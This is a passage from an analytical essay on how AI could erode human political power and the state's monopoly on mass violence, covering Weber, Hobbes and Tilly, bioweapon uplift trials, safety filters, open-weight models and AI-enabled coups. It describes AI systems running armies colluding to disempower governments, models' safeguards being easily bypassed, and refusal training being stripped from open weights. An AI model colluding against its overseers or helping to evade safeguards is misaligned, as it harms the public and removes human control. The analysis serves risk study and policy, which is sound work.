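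If people lose political power as they lose economic importance, they should secure their position while they still have both. *Position* recommends that governments pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. Davidson suggests that the state give everyone a sum from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the income. If that sum matched Norway's fund per person and earned 4 percent, it would pay $12,000 a year. People would no longer need the government to grant them money each year, but they would still depend on it to respect their property.

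*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing only processes that make things worse, as if people would not resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters fought over AI in their 2023 strike. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better able to absorb the loss of jobs. The criticism is fair, and it makes a smooth slide into powerlessness unlikely. But the textile workers did not stop the spread of power looms, and strikes work because employers need the strikers. People will have the best chance of winning such conflicts early, while firms still need many of them. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that countries that hold back on AI risk falling behind those that don't.

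### Loss of control or only inequality?

Davidson thinks a small group of owners, executives and officials is much more likely to end up with most of the power than everyone is to lose it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite AI alignment being solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that leaders might well give power away. They could accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then left everything to their AI, and each leader who accepted would put pressure on the rest.

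Davidson has the stronger argument, but the disagreement matters less than it seems to. If control of the future belongs to people at large, humanity loses it long before the last billionaire does. Inequality alone is different from this loss of control. In an added note, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, describes humanity's collective position and its ability to change society as the main concern, and inequality between people as secondary.

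Drago and Laine's best case is a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but nobody without capital can affect the wider world. Its voters would have kept control if they could still tax the owners and dismiss the government, but they would have lost it, however comfortable they were, if every government they elected gave way whenever an AI firm threatened to leave. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national output and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. Counting how often voters get a policy that the largest taxpayers oppose would be a more direct measure of control.

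## What the state's monopoly on mass violence is

A government can make an unwilling AI firm pay its taxes because the government has police and an army and the firm doesn't. The claim that AI could end the state's monopoly on mass violence is about the most extreme form of this advantage, the ability to kill thousands of people. The word "monopoly" comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who was defining something slightly different.

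### Weber's definition

In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) defined the state by the means it uses, because he thought its aims could not define it. He described a state as a group of people that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a given ...".

The claim to legitimacy concerns who has the right to use force. Weber held that other people and institutions have this right only to the extent that the state permits it. For example, the state lets a boxer hit an opponent and a shopkeeper hold a thief until the police arrive. A murder doesn't break the monopoly, because hardly anybody thinks the murderer had a right to commit it. In Weber's account, people accept the state's claim out of tradition, devotion to a leader, or belief in the law.

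The word "successfully" means that a state must actually be able to enforce its claim. A government in exile may have a good claim, but it isn't a state in Weber's sense if nobody at home obeys it. He thought rulers need the material means of force and a staff whose loyalty they keep with pay and honour. In older kingdoms the staff often owned those means, as when a lord brought his own armed men to the king's war. In a modern state the staff own none of them, so a colonel who resigns can't keep the tanks he commanded.

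Territory sets the limits of the claim, since France has no monopoly on force in Spain.

Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force within a territory. The monopoly on mass violence concerns only the capacity for such violence, which nearly two hundred states share very unequally. It has little to do with territory, because missiles and epidemics cross borders.

### Protection and protection rackets

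The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic reason for accepting a monopoly on force in *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after years of civil war. He argued that people are roughly equal because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by plotting in secret or joining with others. Since anyone might attack, even people who would happily leave their neighbours alone have a reason to strike first. Hobbes called this condition war even when nobody is fighting, just as bad weather means more than a shower or two. Nobody living in it would bother to farm, build or trade.

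Hobbes argued that promises don't solve the problem, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He wanted everyone to hand over the right to govern themselves to one ruler or assembly, on condition that everyone else did the same. The ruler would be strong enough to frighten them all into keeping the peace. He admitted that rulers would stay in a state of war with each other, like gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, but thought this less miserable than war between individuals because rulers protected their subjects' work.

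The argument depends on a state that can intimidate any private person. Hobbes thought people were roughly equal because even the weakest could kill the strongest. If a lone attacker could kill a city, that equality would return on a much larger scale, and his reasoning would support a far more powerful state.

Few people ever agreed to such a bargain. The historian Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, thought that European rulers looked more like racketeers, who create a danger and then charge for protection from it. In an example he borrows from the economic historian Frederic Lane, a prince who needs 50 million pounds to hold off his enemies and keep order collects 75 million in taxes and keeps the other 25 million.

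In Tilly's account, European kings built states as a by-product of trying to beat their rivals. War cost money, so they borrowed and taxed. To tax, they needed officials and had to disarm anyone strong enough to refuse. For centuries the most dangerous of these were the great lords, whose private armies threatened the kings who relied on them in war. In England, the Tudors broke up the lords' armed bands and pulled down their fortresses. In France, Cardinal Richelieu began doing the same in the 1620s, but it took about another half-century to succeed. Meanwhile the French crown's debt grew from a loan of 200,000 francs in 1522 to about 3 billion francs in 1715, roughly eighteen years of royal revenue. By the later eighteenth century most European monarchs had permanent armies far stronger than any other armed force in their territory.

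Tilly admitted that his essay contained few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name", so it is best read as a sketch. But it fits with Hobbes better than it seems to, because people may have good reason to accept protection from a ruler who offers it out of self-interest. Tilly also thought that where ordinary people resisted hard, rulers conceded rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies.

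He also rejected the purely technological explanation that better cannon made large states inevitable, because new kinds of fortress soon made cannon less effective. But he granted that these fortresses were expensive, which favoured states with more tax revenue. Lane likewise thought that large producers of force had a big cost advantage over small ones. If such advantages won states their monopoly, cheap weapons that work well in small numbers are the most likely to undermine it.

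### What holds the monopoly up

No state has ever monopolised all violence. People everywhere commit murder with fists, knives and guns, and some get away with it. States come closer to monopolising mass violence, but not completely. On September 11, 2001, nineteen men killed almost 3,000 people by using airliners as weapons. Their method depended on surprise and was already failing that morning, when passengers on the fourth plane learned what had happened to the others and fought back.

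Such attacks are rare partly because the materials are scarce. Scarcity is the main obstacle to a private nuclear bomb, but it matters much less for biological weapons, where the main obstacle is skill. Growing germs, keeping them alive and spreading them takes practical experience that people rarely get from books.

Killing many people by conventional means usually takes an organisation with recruits, pay, transport and somewhere to train. The law makes it harder still by restricting weapons. The economist Noah Smith points out in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun.

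Large organisations are also hard to hide. Suppose each member of a plot has a 1 percent chance per year of giving it away, through carelessness, an arrest or a change of heart. A plot of three people would stay hidden for a year 97 percent of the time, a plot of a hundred 37 percent of the time, and a plot of a thousand almost never. A technology that let three people do the work of a hundred would make plots much harder for the police to detect.

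Retaliation deters groups that have something to lose and that governments can find. After September 11, the United States overthrew the Taliban government in Afghanistan, which had sheltered the group responsible. The threat of such a response gives states a strong reason not to hand their worst weapons to private groups. It does little to stop an attacker who wants to die or expects to remain anonymous.

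### A company, militias and a sect

The East India Company was a British trading company with a royal charter to make war, so its army formally fell within Britain's monopoly. It defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and by the early nineteenth century it had roughly 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. But a letter from London took about half a year to arrive, and for decades the company's officers fought largely as they saw fit. Parliament put a government board over the company in 1784, and the Crown took over its lands and army in 1858, after a great rebellion. Britain kept its monopoly on paper throughout and eventually made it real, but in Bengal the company had destroyed the state.

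The monopoly has often already failed in weak states. Mexico recorded more than 30,000 murders in every year from 2018 to 2023, many of them committed by organised crime groups. In Lebanon, the armed movement Hezbollah had more firepower than the national army before its 2024 war with Israel. Private groups can sustain mass violence when the government is too weak to stop them. But they usually need territory they can hold openly, and the strongest often depend on a foreign state, as Hezbollah did on Iran. Tilly noted that lending or selling the means of war to other countries became increasingly common in the twentieth century. States as a group can therefore keep their monopoly even when a particular state loses its own.

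Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the Tokyo subway attack, is a better test of what a private group can do in a strong state. Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union and land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. Bleek draws on *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, whose researchers interviewed members in prison.

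The sect tried for several years to make biological weapons and released what it had made in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, this harmed nobody, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. The sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. The head of the programme had done doctoral studies in virology but lacked hands-on experience with bacteria. Bleek thinks the sect probably never obtained a dangerous agent, and would have struggled to produce and spread one if it had.

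Its chemical weapons did work. The subway attack killed 14 people and, according to Jean Pascal Zanders (2016) in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, injured more than 5,500. It was a terrible crime but fell far short of mass violence as defined here.

Aum's failure is only partly reassuring. Bleek attributes it as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns against generalising from so strange a group. The sect kept trying after every failure, and for years the police did not discover what it was doing. Lack of skill stopped Aum, and that is the obstacle AI seems most likely to remove.

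Nuclear weapons are the opposite case. People have understood the basic principles for decades, but Aum's search for uranium failed, and as far as anyone knows, no non-state actor has ever held a nuclear weapon. An AI tutor would add little, because it can't supply the fissile material.

### Four ways the monopoly could fail

Smith notes that someone with a single nuclear bomb could not defeat the American military, but the military could not stop them from destroying a city. Killing on a large scale is therefore much easier than defeating a state. Private attackers could end the state's monopoly on mass violence by killing on that scale, even if the government they attacked remained in charge.

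| How the monopoly fails | Who can then carry out mass violence | What happens to Weber's monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| The ability spreads to small groups | States and many private people | The state keeps its claim but can't enforce it |
| A company rivals the state | States and one or a few companies | The state's claim holds only while the company accepts it |
| A faction captures the state's force from inside | The state, under people with no right to run it | Capacity survives but legitimacy is lost |
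| AI systems come to hold the force themselves | AI systems, and perhaps some states | No human community has the monopoly |

Small groups would gain most from AI that replaces skill and staff. Smith imagines an angry teenager who has an AI agent design a lethal virus, then find a laboratory to make it and post it to him. The example assumes that the agent is competent, that its safeguards fail and that the laboratory doesn't check its orders. Experiments are needed to determine how much current AI systems help with such an attack.

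A company could meet both conditions. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company's lead of a few months could grow into an enormous lead in ability. The police and the army might then have to depend on that company's AI to protect them from the same AI.

A captured state still has its monopoly on mass violence, strictly speaking, because it still controls the weapons. But the people it was supposed to protect no longer have any say in how those weapons are used. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how small groups could use AI to seize power, describes heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters, and argues that they could succeed even in established democracies.

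If AI systems ran armies and stopped taking orders, they would control the armed force. They would then resemble the armed lords in the older kingdoms Weber described, who served as a ruler's staff but controlled their own weapons. Cotra worries that the systems running the American and Chinese armed forces might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if those systems had different aims.

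*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) would deliberately go some way in this direction. It proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that cooperate to police other AI systems, as perhaps the best defence against selfish ones, but acknowledges that the group might collude or concentrate power. Tilly's comparison of states to protection rackets is a reason to take that danger seriously, because people who depend on a protector are badly placed to refuse its demands.

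### How AI could strengthen the monopoly

AI may instead make states stronger. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition in China, using records of 9,267 incidents of unrest and almost 3 million government contracts. Local authorities bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest in their area. To see whether it worked, the economists looked at weather that usually brings people out to protest. Such weather led to less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition.

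*How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* (Dizikes, 2023) reports that the researchers could not estimate the effect on unrest directly, so this evidence is indirect, and the data end in 2020. The purchases also helped the industry, because firms that won the contracts produced about 49 percent more software products over the next two years. A government that buys tools of repression may get better ones later.

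Democracies use similar tools. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six surveillance, policing and military systems, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and a predictive policing platform in China. They found features that enable repression under both democracies and autocracies, in different mixtures, though they had expected a sharp difference between the two. These features included government records repurposed for policing and human overseers whose checks meant little in practice. Six systems chosen partly for their type can't show how common these features are, but they show that elections alone don't prevent them.

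More capable AI could also solve rulers' problem of keeping their staff loyal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime could ensure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. Crises may also strengthen states. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which compares the power of people, states, companies and AI, expects crises to return physical dominance to states, at the risk of a divided society. A major attack with an AI-designed weapon would probably have this effect, much as the September 11 attacks led to new surveillance powers.

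Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe the two dangers as a "despotic Leviathan", a state with too much control, and an "absent Leviathan", a state that has lost ground to private groups with AI. A country could suffer from both, because AI could strengthen a state against crowds of its own citizens while leaving it more exposed to small groups. Protesters gather in public, where cameras can identify them, but a few people working on a weapon may do nothing visible until they use it.

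AI might also help against hidden plots by connecting facts that officials already have. In 1990 the Japanese police arrested three of Aum's leaders for land fraud without learning that the sect was building chemical weapons plants on the land. Officers later took samples when neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the sect's buildings, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. A system that linked land deals, complaints and purchases might have caught the sect years earlier. It would also have brought together the kind of records that, as Sania and colleagues found, governments can use to punish their opponents.

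## Whether AI could let small groups carry out mass violence

In *The Future of Violence*, the legal scholars Wittes and Blum (2015) used the phrase "technologies of mass empowerment" for tools, such as computer networks, biotechnology and robotics, that let individuals do harm on a scale that once took a large organisation. Hobbes argued that people accept the state's authority in exchange for protection, a bargain that makes sense only if the state can protect them. Wittes and Blum feared that new weapons might leave the state, which Hobbes called the Leviathan, "toothless in a sea of super-empowered smaller fishes", and that governments in this position would lose their legitimacy.

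One of Wittes and Blum's examples, retold in Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019), is a man who tricks women and teenage girls into installing software that secretly records them, then blackmails them. The real culprit lived in California and went to prison for six years. Wittes and Blum moved him to Nigeria, where he might never have been caught. The example shows how far one person can now reach, but nobody dies in it. Many of the new powers individuals have gained are of this kind, so it takes a further argument to show that they could lead to mass killing.

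Earlier inventions also put more force into private hands. *Power to the People*, by the security scholar Cronin, draws lessons from dynamite and the assault rifle. Revolutionaries were throwing dynamite bombs within about fifteen years of its invention in 1867, and they killed many officials and bystanders, but states kept their monopoly on mass violence. Unlike dynamite, AI can teach people, so it could reduce the skill needed for many weapons at once, including biological weapons, which can kill far more people than the attacker meets.

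### Five premises and some arithmetic

The argument that AI will let small groups kill thousands of people has five premises.

1. Most people who would like to carry out such an attack cannot, because they lack the skill.
2. AI can supply the skill.
3. A shortage of materials, money or helpers will not stop them instead.
4. Some people do want to carry out such an attack.
5. Defences will not improve fast enough to make up the difference.

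People find this frightening because AI could greatly increase the number of attempts without making anyone more violent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30,000 people in the world could make a weapon able to kill thousands, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. That would mean 0.03 attempts a year, or about one every 33 years. If AI gave the same skill to 30 million people and the chance of each one trying stayed the same, there would be 30 attempts a year.

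An attempt is not yet a disaster. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break down the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The table adds to the illustration an assumed success rate of one in a hundred, with attempts assumed to be independent.

| People with the skill | Attempts a year | Successes a year | Chance of at least one success in ten years |
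|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 3 | 0.03 | 26% |
| 30 million | 30 | 0.3 | 95% |

Nobody has measured any of these inputs, and several of the assumptions are doubtful. The first is that the share of people who try would stay at one in a million as the pool grows. Amodei's point about ability and motive suggests it would rise, because the newcomers might have less to lose than trained scientists. But someone who needs help with every step may give up sooner than an expert would. The share might also jump after a first successful attack, because more people would then believe that one could work.

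A second assumption is that people either have the skill or don't. A real tutor, human or artificial, improves a student's chances by some amount. The size of that improvement matters because the illustration depends on the number of capable people growing a thousandfold.

The estimate of 30 plots a year also assumes that defences stay the same. In practice, police could learn from each plot how to detect others, and governments would probably restrict AI, laboratories or both long before the tenth. The estimate therefore applies only if AI has completely replaced skill and nobody has reacted. It is a useful warning about how quickly the risk could grow, but it isn't a forecast.

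### From written plans to virology tests

"Uplift" is researchers' term for the help that AI gives beyond other available means, and most early attempts to measure it found little. RAND ran one of the first controlled studies, on AI models from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The p-value was 0.64, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three. OpenAI published a similar trial in January 2024 with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates. Those who could use GPT-4 as well as the internet did slightly better, but not by enough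 to rule out chance.

These results are now mostly of historical interest because a study of fifteen teams could detect only a very large effect, and the models were much weaker than today's. By 2025 models were beating specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in laboratory work with viruses and excludes explicitly hazardous material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in 2025 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on this test, even on questions in the experts' own specialities.

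In 2025, AI companies began taking precautions against the danger that their models could help people make biological weapons, without being sure that the danger was real. Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) explains that one group had only basic internet resources, another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic added protections when it released Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background. OpenAI took a similar precaution with a product that could operate a computer for its user, though the company says in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help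 a novice cause severe biological harm.

### Novices in a real laboratory

A model that answers virologists' questions may still be poor at teaching a novice to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and received safety training but no scientific instruction.

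On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In a survey before the results came out, experts and experienced forecasters had on average expected 27 percent and 12 percent. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, confidence in AI fell among those using it and rose among those who weren't.

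AI did help with parts of the work. People with AI succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. They also got further through almost every procedure. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, but a tenfold improvement is very unlikely.

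If AI raised the number of capable people by the same 1.4-fold, the illustrative rate would rise from one attempt every 33 years to one every 24. Even at the top of the range, it would be only one every 13 years. Small gains can in principle multiply over a long process. Someone with a 50 percent chance at each of five steps finishes 3 percent of the time, while someone with a 70 percent chance at each finishes 17 percent of the time. However, the pooled estimate for completing the three core tasks together was 1.32, which shows no sign of such multiplication.

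Without AI, five people with little or no laboratory experience completed the core tasks in eight weeks using only the internet. Most participants were undergraduates and half studied biological subjects, so they weren't typical of the public, but there are millions of such students. If this kind of skill were the main obstacle, far more than 30,000 people could already overcome it. Either premise 1 is partly wrong, or the study didn't test the skills that matter most. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment, the materials and a list of harmless tasks, and participants never had to set up a laboratory, choose a dangerous organism, produce it in quantity or deliver it.

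The trial is better evidence about AI in the middle of 2025 than at the end of 2026. The models were chatbots that gave text advice, and they often got details wrong on the hardest task. Participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded a picture. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Novices at a computer

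AI helps much more with work that people can do on a screen. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests for which expert scores existed, the novices with AI beat experts who had worked without it. Nearly 90 percent said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

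Only 57 people took part, and ten of them did all the written work, so the exact figure is uncertain. The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, because the novices asked the wrong questions or overruled good answers. This suggests that how novices use AI partly limits how much it helps them, and that an agent that plans the work and tells a person what to do next would depend less on good questions. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers.

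The largest study of attack planning had less worrying results for biology. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 non-experts, most of whom had taken at least one relevant course, and had them write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had only the internet, another had an unreleased AI model, and a third wrote a plan with the internet and revised it with the model the next day. Experts who didn't know which plans had AI help then graded them. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as real only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written with the model from the start and in plans revised with it.

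Only the radiological plans improved enough to pass the study's threshold, and the biological plans improved least. Taking the lowest of several average ratings, the experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans a 2.6 percent chance of causing mass casualties, compared with 21 percent for the radiological ones. The study defined mass casualties as at least 100 people killed or injured. Spreading radioactive material can cause panic and make a district uninhabitable, but it is unlikely to kill thousands, so the one kind of attack with a confirmed improvement probably wouldn't break the state's monopoly on mass violence. After Amazon retrained the model and improved its filters, the radiological improvement also fell below the threshold.

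A much smaller trial from November shows how averages can mislead. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 20 people without a scientific education who had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historic pandemic virus. Ten used Beam, the company's new open-weight model, and ten used Kimi K3, another company's open-weight model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, while one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total.

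Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't support this because it had no comparison group working without AI. The single high score also deserves more attention than the company gave it, because the argument about mass violence concerns rare individuals. A tool that does nothing for nine people but brings the tenth most of the way to being able to carry out mass violence would be dangerous. But one person's score might equally reflect luck or unusual talent, and it would take a larger trial to find out.

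### What AI companies say about their newest models

The published laboratory evidence is more than a year behind the best models, so evidence on the newest ones comes mainly from the companies' own assessments. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones.

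In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had reached the first threshold but not the second. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the thresholds, again with some uncertainty.

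Meeting the first threshold appears to establish premise 2, since the argument is about AI helping a person with basic training to make a known weapon. But "could meaningfully help" covers anything from saving a week to enabling someone to make a weapon they otherwise couldn't. Anthropic bases its judgement on tests of the model and trials with people, but it also sets the threshold, does the testing and sells the product. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* urges the company to develop new tests with outsiders, run larger trials with people, and commission independent assessments of the risk. These are sensible requests, but repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with late-2026 models would be more informative still. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of its own laboratory trials.

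Premise 2 now looks true for knowledge, planning and computer work. For hands-on work, the best evidence shows a small benefit, but it comes from models that are now out of date. The benefit has probably grown since, though nobody has shown that it comes close to multiplying the number of capable people by a thousand.

### Materials, motives and defences

Premise 3 is more plausible for biology than for nuclear weapons, but a biological attack still needs equipment, supplies and somewhere to work. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders, and AI might help people get round the checks. Reflection AI tested this on a computer with 13 open-weight models. AI judges gave the best model an average score of 46 percent and Beam 28 percent. The test involved no real orders and did not use commercial suppliers' checks, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a real order would get through.

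Attackers are also limited by their need for helpers. A plotter used to have to choose between working alone, which is safer, and recruiting people with expertise. Kempkey and colleagues think AI offers some of both advantages, since it gives adaptable advice without any risk of betrayal, unless the company running it is monitoring its use. They expect that AI will probably increase both the number of attacks and the share that succeed. They are much less confident that attacks will become more severe, because better planning doesn't remove the physical obstacles.

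Aum Shinrikyo shows that some people want to kill on a large scale, but they may be rarer than the list of terrorist groups suggests. Brian Fishman, who once led Facebook's work against terrorists and hate groups, points out that many groups calibrate their violence carefully. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026), he therefore expects some of them to use biology to disrupt a society rather than destroy it. A movement that wants territory, recruits or recognition would gain little from an epidemic that killed its own supporters. Premise 4 needs only a few people without such concerns, and they almost certainly exist.

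Filters are the defence that companies control most directly. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its public model, filters switched many questions about biology to a less capable model. Anthropic narrowed these filters in August, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of switches fell by about 85 percent in testing. The earlier filters had also caught users asking about symptoms or lab results. A filter that catches nearly every dangerous question will also catch many harmless ones, so a company that wants doctors and students as customers always has a reason to loosen it.

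Public health is the last defence, and AI can also speed up the design of tests, drugs and vaccines. But design is no longer the slowest step. In 2020 scientists had a candidate COVID-19 vaccine within weeks of getting the virus's genetic sequence, yet regulators in Britain and the United States did not approve a vaccine for emergency use until December, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. An attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose when. Blum found hope in the number of defenders. In Harvard Law School's *Power and Peril to the People*, she describes each person as "naked, vulnerable, menacing, and essential", because ordinary people and private firms can help protect others as well as attack them. Premise 5 may well hold for a few years after AI can teach laboratory skills well, which is long enough to matter even if defenders eventually catch up.

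### Drones and targeted killing

Fishman thinks the debate about epidemics has distracted people from a more immediate threat. He expects AI to help small groups kill chosen victims from a distance, probably with drones, and considers such attacks inevitable and likely within a few years. Armies hold back from autonomous weapons partly because hitting the wrong target has serious consequences for them. Terrorists attack soft targets and can tolerate many more mistakes, so cheap AI that no army would trust may be good enough for them. Fishman co-founded Cinder, which sells safety services to AI companies, and he discloses his commercial interest in the subject. His argument still seems right, because it depends on AI that already exists.

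Criminals have adopted drones quickly even without much AI. Kempkey and colleagues report that Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. They add that, so far, such groups have gained human skill from war zones rather than knowledge of AI.

The researchers Maas, Matteucci and Cooke concluded that swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, because of production limits and cost. But they defined a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths, and they compared swarms with existing weapons of mass destruction, which a small group can't get. Their conclusion therefore doesn't rule out an attack that kills a few thousand people.

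A better reason for doubt is that drones kill roughly in proportion to how many the attackers launch, unlike a germ that spreads from person to person. AI can replace the pilots, but somebody still has to buy, store, arm and launch the drones, and a private order for thousands of them would attract attention. A cartel with territory and money could do it, though cartels can already kill thousands of people a year with guns. Drones make assassination and small massacres easier for a handful of people in a well-policed country, but they don't yet put mass violence within reach. The attacks could still badly damage a state's claim to protect its citizens, which is what worried Wittes and Blum.

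### Cyberattacks

AI's effect is easiest to see in hacking. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the model, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown weaknesses in several well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step.

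Very little hacking amounts to mass violence. Theft, blackmail and leaked records ruin lives but rarely kill. A cyberattack could kill thousands only indirectly, for example by shutting down power, water or hospitals for a long time. In February 2021, a storm left millions of Texans without electricity in freezing weather and killed 246 people by the state's count. To kill thousands, an attacker would have to cause something considerably worse and stop engineers from repairing it.

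Defenders also have an advantage in software that they lack in biology, because engineers can send a repair to millions of computers within days, and nobody can update human bodies that fast. Hospitals and water companies are often slow to install repairs, but for the next few years this advantage makes cyberattacks more likely to raise the risk of mass violence indirectly than to cause it directly. For example, a thief who copied the files of a guarded AI model could run it without its maker's filters.

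### What open-weight models change

People can run an open-weight model without a company's filters or monitoring, so the only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which users can undo. Many open-weight models need little retraining to remove these refusals. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on 398 high-risk biology requests, all of which a model should refuse under the test's rules. The three most cautious models refused 77, 65 and 61 percent of the requests, and the other ten each refused 36 percent or less.

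These models also outscored experts on two biology tests. On the text questions in the 2026 edition of the Virology Capabilities Test, experts scored 21.1 percent, Beam scored 52 percent and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 percent. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models beat the experts. Written expertise in virology is therefore already free to download. This is less alarming for now because 17 of Reflection AI's 20 novices had such a model for five hours and produced nothing of value. But governments can no longer prevent premise 2 from coming true by controlling knowledge alone, so they will have to rely more on the physical steps, such as checking DNA orders, and on medical defences.

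Reflection AI released Beam after judging that it added no material risk compared with similar open-weight models. This is a reasonable test for a single release, since the similar models would still have been available if Beam had been withheld. But if the test is applied to every release, it does not limit how much the total risk can grow. If each new model gives an attacker 10 percent more help than the strongest one already available, each increase can be judged small, yet after ten releases the help is 2.6 times what it was. A company could avoid this problem by comparing what people can do with each new model to what they can do without AI, as Hong and colleagues did.

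## Whether an AI company could rival the state

Unlike a terrorist with a downloaded AI model, who has to hide from the state, an AI company operates openly, pays taxes and may even supply the army. Whether such a company could still come to rival the state became a practical question in early 2026, when Anthropic and the United States government disputed how the military could use Claude.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

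American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Their contract terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive hacking. But from the start, the terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets with no person involved.

In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two.

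Amodei gave different reasons for each. On surveillance, he said the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a complete picture of anyone's life. He said fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove vital to national defence, but that today's AI was not reliable enough to run them. He offered to help with research to make it more reliable.

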